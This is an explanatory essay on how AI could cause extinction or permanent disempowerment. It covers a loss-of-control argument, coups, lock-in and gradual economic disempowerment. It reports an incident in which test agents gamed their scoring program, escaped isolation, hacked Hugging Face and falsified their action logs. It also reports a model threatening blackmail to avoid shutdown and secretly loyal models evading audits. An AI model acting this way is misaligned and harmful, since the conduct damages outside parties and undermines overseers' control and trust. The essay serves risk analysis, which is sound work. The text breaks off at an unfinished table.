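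## Harms that could end human life

Nobody can recall a model that criminals have downloaded, but the police can still arrest the criminals. The main argument that AI could end human life concerns something harder to stop, an AI system that works against the people trying to switch it off. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers train AI systems to pursue goals.
2. Some of the goals that a system learns differ from the ones its developers intended.
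3. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so the system tends to seek them.
4. A sufficiently capable system can prevent people from correcting it.
5. The system then kills everyone or leaves people permanently powerless.

A "goal" here means an outcome that the system's actions tend to bring about. The argument doesn't require an AI to be conscious or to hate anyone.

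Companies are already taking the first step. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, observe that the leading companies are concentrating on agents that can plan and act across almost all the tasks people do. Commercial incentives matter most at this step. Customers will pay more for an agent that finishes a week's work than for a program that answers questions, and the agent becomes more useful each time they let it do something new, such as spend money or run code. A misaligned system would need the same permissions at step 4. Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. They think it could provide many of AI's scientific benefits, but a company that sold nothing else would leave the market for agents to its rivals.

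Step 2 can happen in two ways. In goal misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives the example of an AI trained to collect points in a racing game, which learned to go round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. In goal misgeneralisation, developers reward the right thing, but the system learns a different goal that happens to produce the same behaviour during training. For example, if a system is honest whenever testers check its answers, the tests can't show whether it has learned to be honest or to be honest only when someone is checking.

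The third step assumes only that, as A. Nobody points out, a system can't finish its task once someone has switched it off. The system doesn't have to value its own survival. Brookings describes a test in which an Anthropic model sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down. But a system may have a reason to do something and still not do it. Most employees could get more of what they want by stealing from work, but they don't. Developers might similarly be able to train a system to accept correction even when this interferes with its task.

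Step 4 makes the harm irreversible. Before it, the developer can fix a bad goal by retraining or deleting the model. Afterwards, three things could prevent this. If the system has copied itself to many machines, people have to find every copy, because any they miss can spread again. If it has its own income and computing power, no company can stop it by closing an account. And if it plans better than people do, it can prepare for their attempts to stop it.

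People already cope with computer worms, which copy themselves, and criminal gangs, which have their own money. Defenders can study a worm that never changes its methods, and gangs make mistakes. Superior planning is therefore the most important of the three abilities, but there is also the least evidence for it.

In step 5, a system might kill people to stop them interfering, or as a side effect of using land and energy that people need. It could also leave people alive but with no say in their future, which is also an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Bengio and colleagues make the weak claim that nobody has proved such scenarios impossible, and they concede that the likelihood is unknown. They argue for caution because the harm would be so severe.

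### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The best evidence on steps 2 and 3 comes from the attack on Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused some of its training. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer and retrieve a piece of data to prove it had succeeded.

Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. They began leaving messages for each other in a shared system for installing software, found a way onto the internet, and broke into other companies' computers.

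METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. The agents mainly tried to fool the program that scored the test, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how that program worked.

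The attack was unnecessary even for the agents' own goal. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the data they needed. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. One reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It paused, and then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

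OpenAI missed an early chance to stop this. In late May, some of its staff saw an agent using the message board. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared system. The security team closed one route into the system and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. But the leaders responsible for the repair didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed. By July 8 agents in the new tests had found another way to leave messages.

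The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Other agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. The next day, OpenAI linked the activity to the break-in Hugging Face had announced on July 16. It later locked away the weights of the model most responsible.

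The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

### Why both sides cite the incident

The incident clearly supports step 2. OpenAI wanted to know how capable the agents were, but the agents pursued a passing score. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI first understood the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more frequent during training and that the training had rewarded it.

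The incident also provides some support for step 3, since some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. It offers less evidence of self-preservation, because some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result.

The evidence for step 4 is thin. The agents tried to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is worrying because people rely on these records to find out what an agent has done. But OpenAI's staff could still end the tests once they understood what was happening, and a sceptic can fairly say that the agents were pursuing a test score rather than power.

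The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, in August 2025. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September 2026, describes the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of how people could lose control of AI. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, lists three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel says that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents, particularly as the agents become more capable and better at hiding their activity. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

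The panel is right that the containment of these agents is weak evidence about whether people could contain better ones. For the same reason, we can't conclude from the incident that better agents would escape for good. The panel's support for the loss-of-control argument also isn't entirely independent of the 2025 paper, since Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and is the paper's lead author.

One of the three investigators was more alarmed, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, in their personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. It could be the last if later agents learn to hide better, because investigators pieced this attack together largely from messages and reasoning that the agents had left behind.

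Other critics think talk of misalignment lets OpenAI off too lightly. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the UN panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour risk supplying the company with a defence.

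They have a good case that OpenAI was responsible. It chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards, connected the agents to a shared system and failed to act on what its staff had seen in May. The panel itself says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. But a company can be to blame for an accident and still have built a machine that does things nobody told it to do. OpenAI's decisions bear on premise 1 and the agents' behaviour on premise 2. Better security would have prevented this attack, but researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say it won't be enough on its own as agents become more capable.

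### Agents that pay for themselves

The agents in July ran on computers that OpenAI was paying for. In a scenario that Axios reported in September, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, becoming something like "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies". Ball thinks a genuine loss of control is entirely possible if people do not act.

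Whether such agents would spread depends partly on whether they earn enough to set up new copies faster than existing ones are shut down. As an invented example, suppose that each copy costs $1,000 a month to run and earns $1,200, and that setting up another copy costs $1,000. The number of copies can then grow by 20% a month, or about ninefold in a year. It falls if cloud providers, banks and the police together shut down more than about 17% of them each month.

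AI agents that have to hide might not earn enough from honest work, because they would struggle to compete with an AI company that could sell the same labour openly. They might find fraud more profitable. That would give banks and the police more reason to hunt them down, but investigators might never find every copy, just as companies still find old computer worms on neglected machines.

By itself, this would be irreversible but not existential, because agents that depend on human customers or victims have a reason to keep people alive. The danger would grow if the agents became better at planning or if the economy came to rely on them. It would also take longer to notice, because a self-sustaining agent might look like another small online business from the outside.

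### Engineered disease

AI could also help people kill on a very large scale even if it stays under human control. Someone who wants to cause a pandemic may lack the expertise, and AI might provide part of it. The UN panel warns in its preliminary report of July 2026 that advanced technical abilities may allow novices to misuse AI in several fields, including biotechnology (quoted in The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*). Safeguards help least with open-weight models because users can remove them.

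A pandemic could kill very many people and still leave survivors able to rebuild. Some people live in remote places, some would probably have better immunity than others, and governments and families would try to limit contact once they saw the danger. A disease also can't plan how to reach the people it has missed. Buildings, machines and libraries would remain, although so many deaths might make it hard to supply food and electricity. A permanent collapse is possible, but it would require much more than a high death toll.

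An AI system that had reached step 4 could use disease as one of several weapons and then attack the survivors. This harm would be permanent because people would have lost control of the AI.

### What researchers said when asked

Nobody has built superintelligent AI, so there is no record of how often it leads to extinction. Surveys instead measure what people believe about the risk. The most cited is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, 2025). It was conducted in October 2023 among 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

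*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey that a University College London team ran in June and July 2024. The survey included an open question about what worried respondents most.

| Who answered | What the question was | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%; 47% gave at least 10% |
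| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | How likely is that outcome because people can't control AI? | Median 10%; 51% gave at least 10% |
| 88 skilled forecasters, 2022 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | Median 0.38% |
| 3,718 AI researchers, 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |

The outcome in the second question is one way the outcome in the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median answer to the second question was twice as high. Grace and colleagues gave the questions to different random groups, and people tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. When almost half of a group answers 10% or more, a few more such answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The doubling is therefore weak evidence of what researchers believe, and neither figure is very precise.

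Wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every *occupation*, they didn't give a 50% chance until 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks.

Who chose to respond also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the 2023 survey went to about 20,000 researchers, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined because so many questions were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. Others pointed out that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received money from funders concerned about that risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should establish whether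 researchers are worried about it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, and that seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes. They couldn't check whether worried people were more likely to reply than unworried ones of the same age and field.

The London survey has the same weakness. The team invited 99,516 people and analysed responses from about 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. It is good evidence that most AI researchers don't think about extinction first, but not that they consider it very unlikely. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk.

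The skilled forecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. A group of AI experts in the same study put the risk at 3%, eight times the forecasters' estimate. The experts know more about the technology, but people who choose a field may also overrate its importance.

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for AI killing all humans within the next decade. This is a much stronger claim than the survey medians, because it has a near deadline and leaves out disempowerment. Like Coxon's estimate, it is a personal judgement, and experience won't settle it soon. If the risk is 10% over ten years, spread evenly, there is a 97% chance that the first three years will pass without a catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at zero would also expect those years to be safe, so a safe outcome would give neither person much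 reason to change their mind.

These figures show that many people who know the technology don't regard extinction as absurd, but none of them is a measured frequency like the share of flights that crash. Both surveys also predate the events of 2026, so they may not reflect what researchers think now.

### Physical limits and checkpoints

AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but very unlikely. They disputed the common analogy that more intelligent species wipe out less intelligent ones. Intelligence does not usually decide such cases, they wrote, since the spread of plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction of much cleverer animals. One species destroys another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing the environment.

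Richards and colleagues argued that AI can't do any of these on its own. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so an intelligent system would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. It would also need people to give it control of weapons capable of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues call these developments "natural checkpoints" at which people could intervene, because each would take time and be visible.

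This objection is strong against scenarios in which an AI kills everyone soon, but weaker against an AI that can wait. An AI that understands it depends on people has a reason to cooperate until it no longer needs them, and its good behaviour in the meantime would encourage people to automate more. Companies would also profit from each step towards a fully automated economy, so people might notice every checkpoint and still not stop, as in Kokotajlo's second example.

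Dependence on human workers would also protect people only from extinction. An AI could keep them alive and still make all the important decisions, much as people do with horses. It might also get people to do physical work for it by paying or deceiving them. Richards and colleagues suggest training people and building software to resist manipulation, as companies do against phishing. That would help, but phishing still works often enough to be profitable.

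The essay also compares treating the risk of extinction as a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because even a tiny chance of an infinitely bad hell is decisive. The comparison is fair to arguments that rely on infinite stakes, but a probability of 5% or even 1% would justify action without them, since people insure their houses against less likely fires. The real disagreement is about the probability, and the essay gives reasons to think it is low but doesn't estimate it.

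Richards and colleagues suspect that most AI researchers don't really accept the wager, because they keep doing AI research and don't want governments to regulate it like nuclear weapons. Hubinger is a counterexample, since he takes the risk of extinction seriously and still works at Anthropic.

Their worry about priorities is more persuasive. Governments can pass only so many laws, and working on superintelligence takes time away from addressing surveillance or fraud. But the two don't always compete. Monitoring that catches an AI agent breaking into another company's computers protects people today and would also help against a more dangerous system.

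### Doubts about rapid self-improvement

Many accounts of extinction assume that AI will improve itself too quickly for people to react. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that this is much less likely than supporters of the idea think. Ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances, so each improvement takes more research than the last. The slowest part of research, which may be building chips and power stations, also limits its overall speed. If AI instantly did 90% of the work on a project but the other 10% took as long as before, the project would go only ten times faster.

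The researchers in the 2023 survey were divided over the argument that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly right, but gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them.

Recent events have weakened some older doubts about what AI could do. In July 2025 Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. It also argued that the usual ways of improving models were running out. By September 2026 OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", and one of its unreleased models had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.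 In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander objects to sceptics who dismiss the abilities a dangerous AI would need as "magic". He recalls that people once used the same word for obtaining billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies later did by ordinary means.

This record is a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do. But it doesn't address Thorstad's point about how improvement would continue once AI is doing most of the research. Even if AI were very good at mathematics, waiting for a factory could still delay further improvement.

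The loss-of-control argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, though, because a system could reach step 4 after ten years of steady progress as well as after ten weeks of rapid progress. Ten years would give developers many more incidents like the one in July to learn from, and would give governments time to use the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe. Slow progress would help much less if the systems also learned to hide their faults, since developers can only fix the faults they find.

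## Harms that could make power permanent

People could also lose control of their future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power. Or companies and governments could replace people with AI one job at a time, until those in charge had little reason to listen to anyone else. Most people would probably survive either outcome, and some might live very comfortably.

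Under Bostrom's definition, neither outcome is an existential catastrophe unless it is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for survivors' permanent disempowerment: they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. There is much more evidence about how people might lose influence than about what would stop them from regaining it.

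### How a few people could seize power

A dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to arrest protesters, collect taxes and keep power stations running, and sometimes they refuse. In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check on power, even in an established democracy, by doing their work.

The simplest case is a president or a general who replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader. A country might openly automate its army for ordinary military reasons and build the systems to follow a chain of command headed by one person. If that person ordered the systems to close the parliament, no officer would be there to object.

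The leader of an AI company could do something similar in secret by training models that seem neutral but are loyal to that leader. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that auditors mostly missed such a loyalty in small models when they could only question the models from outside, but checks on the training data caught it. Those checks protect the public only if someone independent of the leader can see the data.

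A small group might also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons, and use it to build power before others notice.

AI could make a plot easier to keep secret by reducing the number of people it needs. Suppose that a plot needs 1,000 people and that each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 23,000. If AI cuts the number of people to ten, the chance rises to about 90%. Real plotters watch one another and don't decide independently, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the smaller plot would still be more likely to stay secret.

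Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties, and buying the most critical systems from several suppliers. Competition between companies helps with the last of these by giving governments several suppliers to choose from. In Gan's model, a single owner of all the frontier companies would develop AI much more slowly and safely, but that owner would also be very well placed to seize power.

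Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons resembles a soldier's refusal to obey an order. But a government can replace one supplier much more easily than it can replace an army.

### Why such rule might last

Dictatorships have ended when the ruler died and the heirs fought, when officials stopped believing in the cause, when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, or when a foreign army invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how AGI could remove most of these threats. The result would be lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that can resist change indefinitely.

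Founders can write down an institution's goals, but each generation of successors interprets them a little differently. A computer can copy an AI system's goals without error, and it can also store the system that interprets them. If a copy's judgement began to drift after long experience, other copies could compare it with the saved original and restart it. A court could then consult the same AI judge, with the same opinions, a thousand years later.

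Copies in many places would protect the institution from fires and assassins. AI police and administrators wouldn't grow old or go on strike, and nobody would need to choose an heir. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years if it could defend itself against outsiders. Their claim concerns what would be technically possible, and it assumes that developers have learned how to give AI the goals they choose.

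The claim is much stronger than saying that AI would help dictators. If a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year, it lasts 50 years on average, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 600 million. AI that removed nine-tenths of the danger would bring the yearly chance down to 0.2% and the average life up to 500 years. That would be terrible, but humanity could still recover. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would need a yearly risk below one in a million. (A regime that kept making itself safer could start with a higher risk.)

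Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but he lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* fills in some of the detail, but nobody can test a design meant to last a million years.

### What could still bring the ruler down

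A ruler who depends on AI needs it to stay loyal. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments won't get this loyalty and that AI will make them less secure in the long run. According to the paper, AI agents can break the law and undermine a regime in ways the regime can't control, and automation will leave many citizens redundant and disaffected.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the point about loyalty, since a dictator whose police behaved like those agents would not be safe for long. A lasting dictatorship therefore requires developers to solve alignment, which would also prevent a loss of control to AI, so the arguments for the two dangers partly conflict. If the AI stopped obeying the dictator, everyone else would still be in danger from the AI. The disaffected citizens seem a weaker threat to the ruler, if he no longer needs their work and can watch all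 of them.

A coup might take only days, so someone could use AI to seize power without keeping a monopoly on good AI for years. Such a monopoly would be hard to keep, because rival countries and open-weight models spread capability, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. But after a coup, the ruler would control the army, the data centres and the internet connections, while a rebel might have only a laptop and a slightly older model.

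Foreign governments would have their own armies and data centres, though they might not risk war with a nuclear power to free its citizens. Even so, the harm would not be global as long as some countries stayed free. A permanent dictatorship in one country would be existential in Bostrom's sense only if it came to dominate the other countries or if they all became permanent dictatorships too.

People have also wrongly predicted permanent rule. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, which fell after twelve years. Optimists can make the same mistake. In a 2024 essay, Amodei used the phrase "eternal 1991" for a future in which AI gives democracies a lasting advantage. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) objects that the essay describes democracy as fragile for several pages and then treats its victory as permanent. Past failures to make rule permanent are good evidence about regimes that depended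 on human helpers, but weaker evidence about a regime that didn't need any, which nobody has yet seen.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if nobody tries to take it. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have even more influence simply because these systems can't work without them.

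Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, skilled workers and willing soldiers, so they have had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments invested in education. Culture has also depended on people, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them.

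If AI does the work better and more cheaply, each of these pressures weakens. Companies sell more to other companies' AI systems and less to workers. Governments can collect taxes and keep order without much cooperation from the public. An ideology that ruins its human followers can keep spreading because AI systems repeat it. A small early example of this kind of spread is Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies easily fell into the same character.

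Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy state to correct an unhealthy economy often just moves the problem. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they get their income back but depend on the state for it, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. If the state restricts manipulative AI content, it gains power over what voters see. Meanwhile, companies that earn a growing share of the country's income can spend more on lobbying and advertising.

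The result might be hard to notice. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are richer than ever but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. Wages are not a reliable warning either. In one simplified model in their paper, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything.

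### Why ordinary profit-seeking is enough

Suppose a bank's claims department costs $10 million a year with human staff and $3 million with AI. Switching to AI would save the bank $7 million a year, but its former employees would lose their wages and their ability to strike, and the public would lose a tiny amount of influence that no bank would measure. If the bank kept its staff for the public's sake, a cheaper rival might take its customers, and the staff could then lose their jobs anyway.

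The lost influence is an externality, like the risk of a disaster in the race models, but nobody has to be reckless for it to happen. The AI can be honest, secure and perfectly obedient, and the bank's managers can be decent people. A safer model could even speed up the process, because customers would trust it with more jobs. Of the existential harms people fear from AI, this one depends most directly on the ordinary pursuit of profit.

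Profit is only one cause. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate to keep up with rival states, and individuals to choose AI companions because they enjoy them. A state-owned economy might replace its workers too. The law also encourages employers to replace people, because they must pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage and safety rules for a person but face few equivalent costs for an AI system. Governments could slow the change somewhat by reducing that difference, without abolishing profit.

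### A state that lives on AI companies

This example compares an imaginary country before and after AI has replaced most of its workers. All figures are invented and in billions of dollars a year. Household income excludes dividends.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Tax on wages, at 40% | 240 | 80 |
| Tax on companies, later mostly AI companies | 60 | 520 |
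| Total revenue | 300 | 600 |
| State payments to households | 60 | 300 |
| Household income (wages after tax plus payments) | 420 | 420 |

Households have the same amount of money as before, and the government has twice as much. But wage taxes have fallen from 80% of the government's revenue to 13%, and state payments have risen from 14% of household income to 71%.

Suppose the government cancels an election and half of all workers strike for a month. Before the change, the government would lose 10 of the 25 billion it collects in a month, and more because company profits would also fall. After the change, it would lose about 3 of 50 billion. It could wait for the strikers to run out of money, and it could also stop their payments.

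The AI companies would be in a much stronger position. If the largest one paid half of all company tax and threatened to leave, the government could lose 43% of its revenue. Ministers would have reason to consult that company before consulting the public.

Citizens in this example can no longer hurt the government by withholding work and taxes. They may still have votes, courts and a free press, and we can't tell from the government's income whether those still work. Citizens might not need to strike if the army would remove a government that cancelled an election, but their loss of economic power matters much more if AI systems that obey the government have replaced the army.

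### Whether taxes and ownership could help

The shift in revenue may never happen. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, argues that AI will not reduce labour's share of income or destroy the tax base. History gives this some support. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that wages have stayed at around 60% of American output for over a century, through electrification and the computer. But they argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to harder ones, whereas AI may do the harder ones too.

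If labour's share does fall, that will limit what a wage tax can raise, because a government can't collect more in wage tax than people earn in wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, suggest relying on consumption taxes instead. In the example, a tax that took a fifth of household spending would raise up to 84 billion, but 60 billion of that would be the government's own payments coming back. Most of the rest would have to come from spending by the owners of the AI companies. A consumption tax can therefore keep the state solvent without making it depend on ordinary people again.

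Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems use most of the economy's resources, leaving little human spending to tax. In a simple version of their model, the best tax on AI capital is then about 4% a year, the rate at which people are commonly estimated to discount the future. The calculation assumes that the government is still willing and able to collect the money for people.

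Many countries have no large AI companies to tax and may end up with neither source of revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which a foreign company supplies the AI, charges a licence fee that local firms can deduct from their taxes, and books the profit abroad. In the model, corporate tax then collects almost nothing. A tax on robots is easy to administer but falls on physical machines, which earn little because their makers compete. A levy on AI revenue raises the most money, while taxing the licence fees as they leave the country and returning the proceeds to residents reduces inequality most.

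*Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, and argues that governments should pass such taxes early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. That is a good reason to act early, but the tax would also give governments revenue that makes citizens less necessary to them. ITIF argues that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment and research.

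Who controls the money afterwards probably matters more. Korinek and Lockwood discuss "Universal Basic Capital", which would give people broad ownership of AI companies. In the example, if households received 300 billion in dividends from their own shares rather than as state payments, the government couldn't punish strikers by stopping a benefit. It would have to confiscate their property, which is more conspicuous and might be blocked by courts.

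Ownership doesn't fully solve the problem, because owners need someone to enforce their rights and can lose influence as the economy changes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Votes, law and the example of oil

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving AI agents a legal form similar to a company. It answers the concern that this would hasten human disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is an important objection to any argument that people will lose power simply because their labour is no longer needed. Retired people do little paid work, but governments take great care not to offend them because they vote.

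Kulveit and colleagues would reply that retired people live in countries sustained by other people's work, where police officers and officials have parents of their own. Laws also need people to interpret and enforce them. Formal rights can survive while politicians rely on AI to tell them what the law means and which policies are possible. But these rights make a reversal easier, since people who still have the vote don't have to win it again.

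Oil states offer the closest real-world comparison. Political scientists call a state funded by such income rather than by its citizens' taxes a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and has less need to listen to the public. Saudi Arabia fits this pattern, but Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. Oil money evidently doesn't destroy democracy by itself, and strong institutions may protect democracy if they exist before the money arrives.

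But most Norwegian adults work and pay high taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither its citizens' labour nor their money. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that oil companies have to bargain with whoever governs the land above the oil, whereas AI companies present AI as something that every country can "grow". A government with no unique resource to withhold from an AI company may have less power over it than an oil state has over an oil company.

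### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the theory leaves out too much of how societies behave. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but say little about what would slow it, such as protest, conflict or a change in public opinion. People who lose their jobs and status may organise, and many of the people AI threatens are skilled professionals who know how to do so. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, and therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

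The objection is right that the theory leaves out resistance, but Jedlička's historical examples are mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Neither revolt stopped the machines. British workers later won the vote and better conditions, when factories needed them. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after their 2023 strike, when studios still needed them. These cases show that people resist, but not that resistance works once nobody needs the people resisting.

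The differences between countries are a better reason for hope, because others could learn from one country's mistakes. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country that restricts AI to protect its citizens' influence may grow more slowly, and the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least say.

### What would block a reversal

Research on how people use AI today can't settle this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real chatbot use for signs of situational disempowerment, in which relying on AI leaves someone with a distorted view of reality or leads them to act against their own values. It distinguishes this from the structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people have fewer ways to influence society. Someone who has taken bad advice from a chatbot can stop asking it. The paper also predicts that workers will compete with teams of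 people and AI before they compete with AI alone. During that period, much of the lost influence would pass to other people, who might be easier to outvote than machines.

*Gradual Disempowerment* calls the final loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but it leaves it to future research to identify the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. A falling wage share would not prove that people had passed one. Anyone who says the loss is permanent has to explain what would stop people from regaining their influence.

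If young people stop training as engineers because AI does the job, a country would need a decade or so to relearn the skills and take the work back, provided people still have books and teachers or an AI that will teach them. Dependence is a more serious obstacle, because switching off the AI that runs food deliveries and hospitals could kill people. A government would have to replace it gradually, over several elections. Competition from other countries could also make every government afraid to go first, although an agreement between governments would remove that fear. These obstacles could delay a reversal for a generation without making it impossible.

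Two other obstacles could last much longer. AI systems that control the police and the army could defeat any attempt at change, however many people supported it. Or AI could shape people's beliefs so thoroughly that they never attempt change at all. Past propaganda has failed partly because the people who produced it could stop believing it, and a machine would not have that problem. To make the loss permanent, though, the persuasion would have to keep working on almost everyone, in every country.

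The gradual route is therefore most likely to become permanent if it leads to automated force, in which case the result is much like that of a coup. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions. Those figures would show how much influence people had handed over. To judge whether people could take it back, researchers would also need to know whether hospitals and water companies could run for a month without AI, and whether the army would obey the winner if the government lost an election.

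## Judging whether it is too late to change course

Whether it is too late to change course depends on what people could still do if they decided to. A single date for "too late" would be misleading, because people could lose three things years apart: the ability to stop a dangerous system, the means to do without it, and the political will to order it stopped.

| Question | Sign that people can still change course | Sign that they can't |
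|---|---|---|
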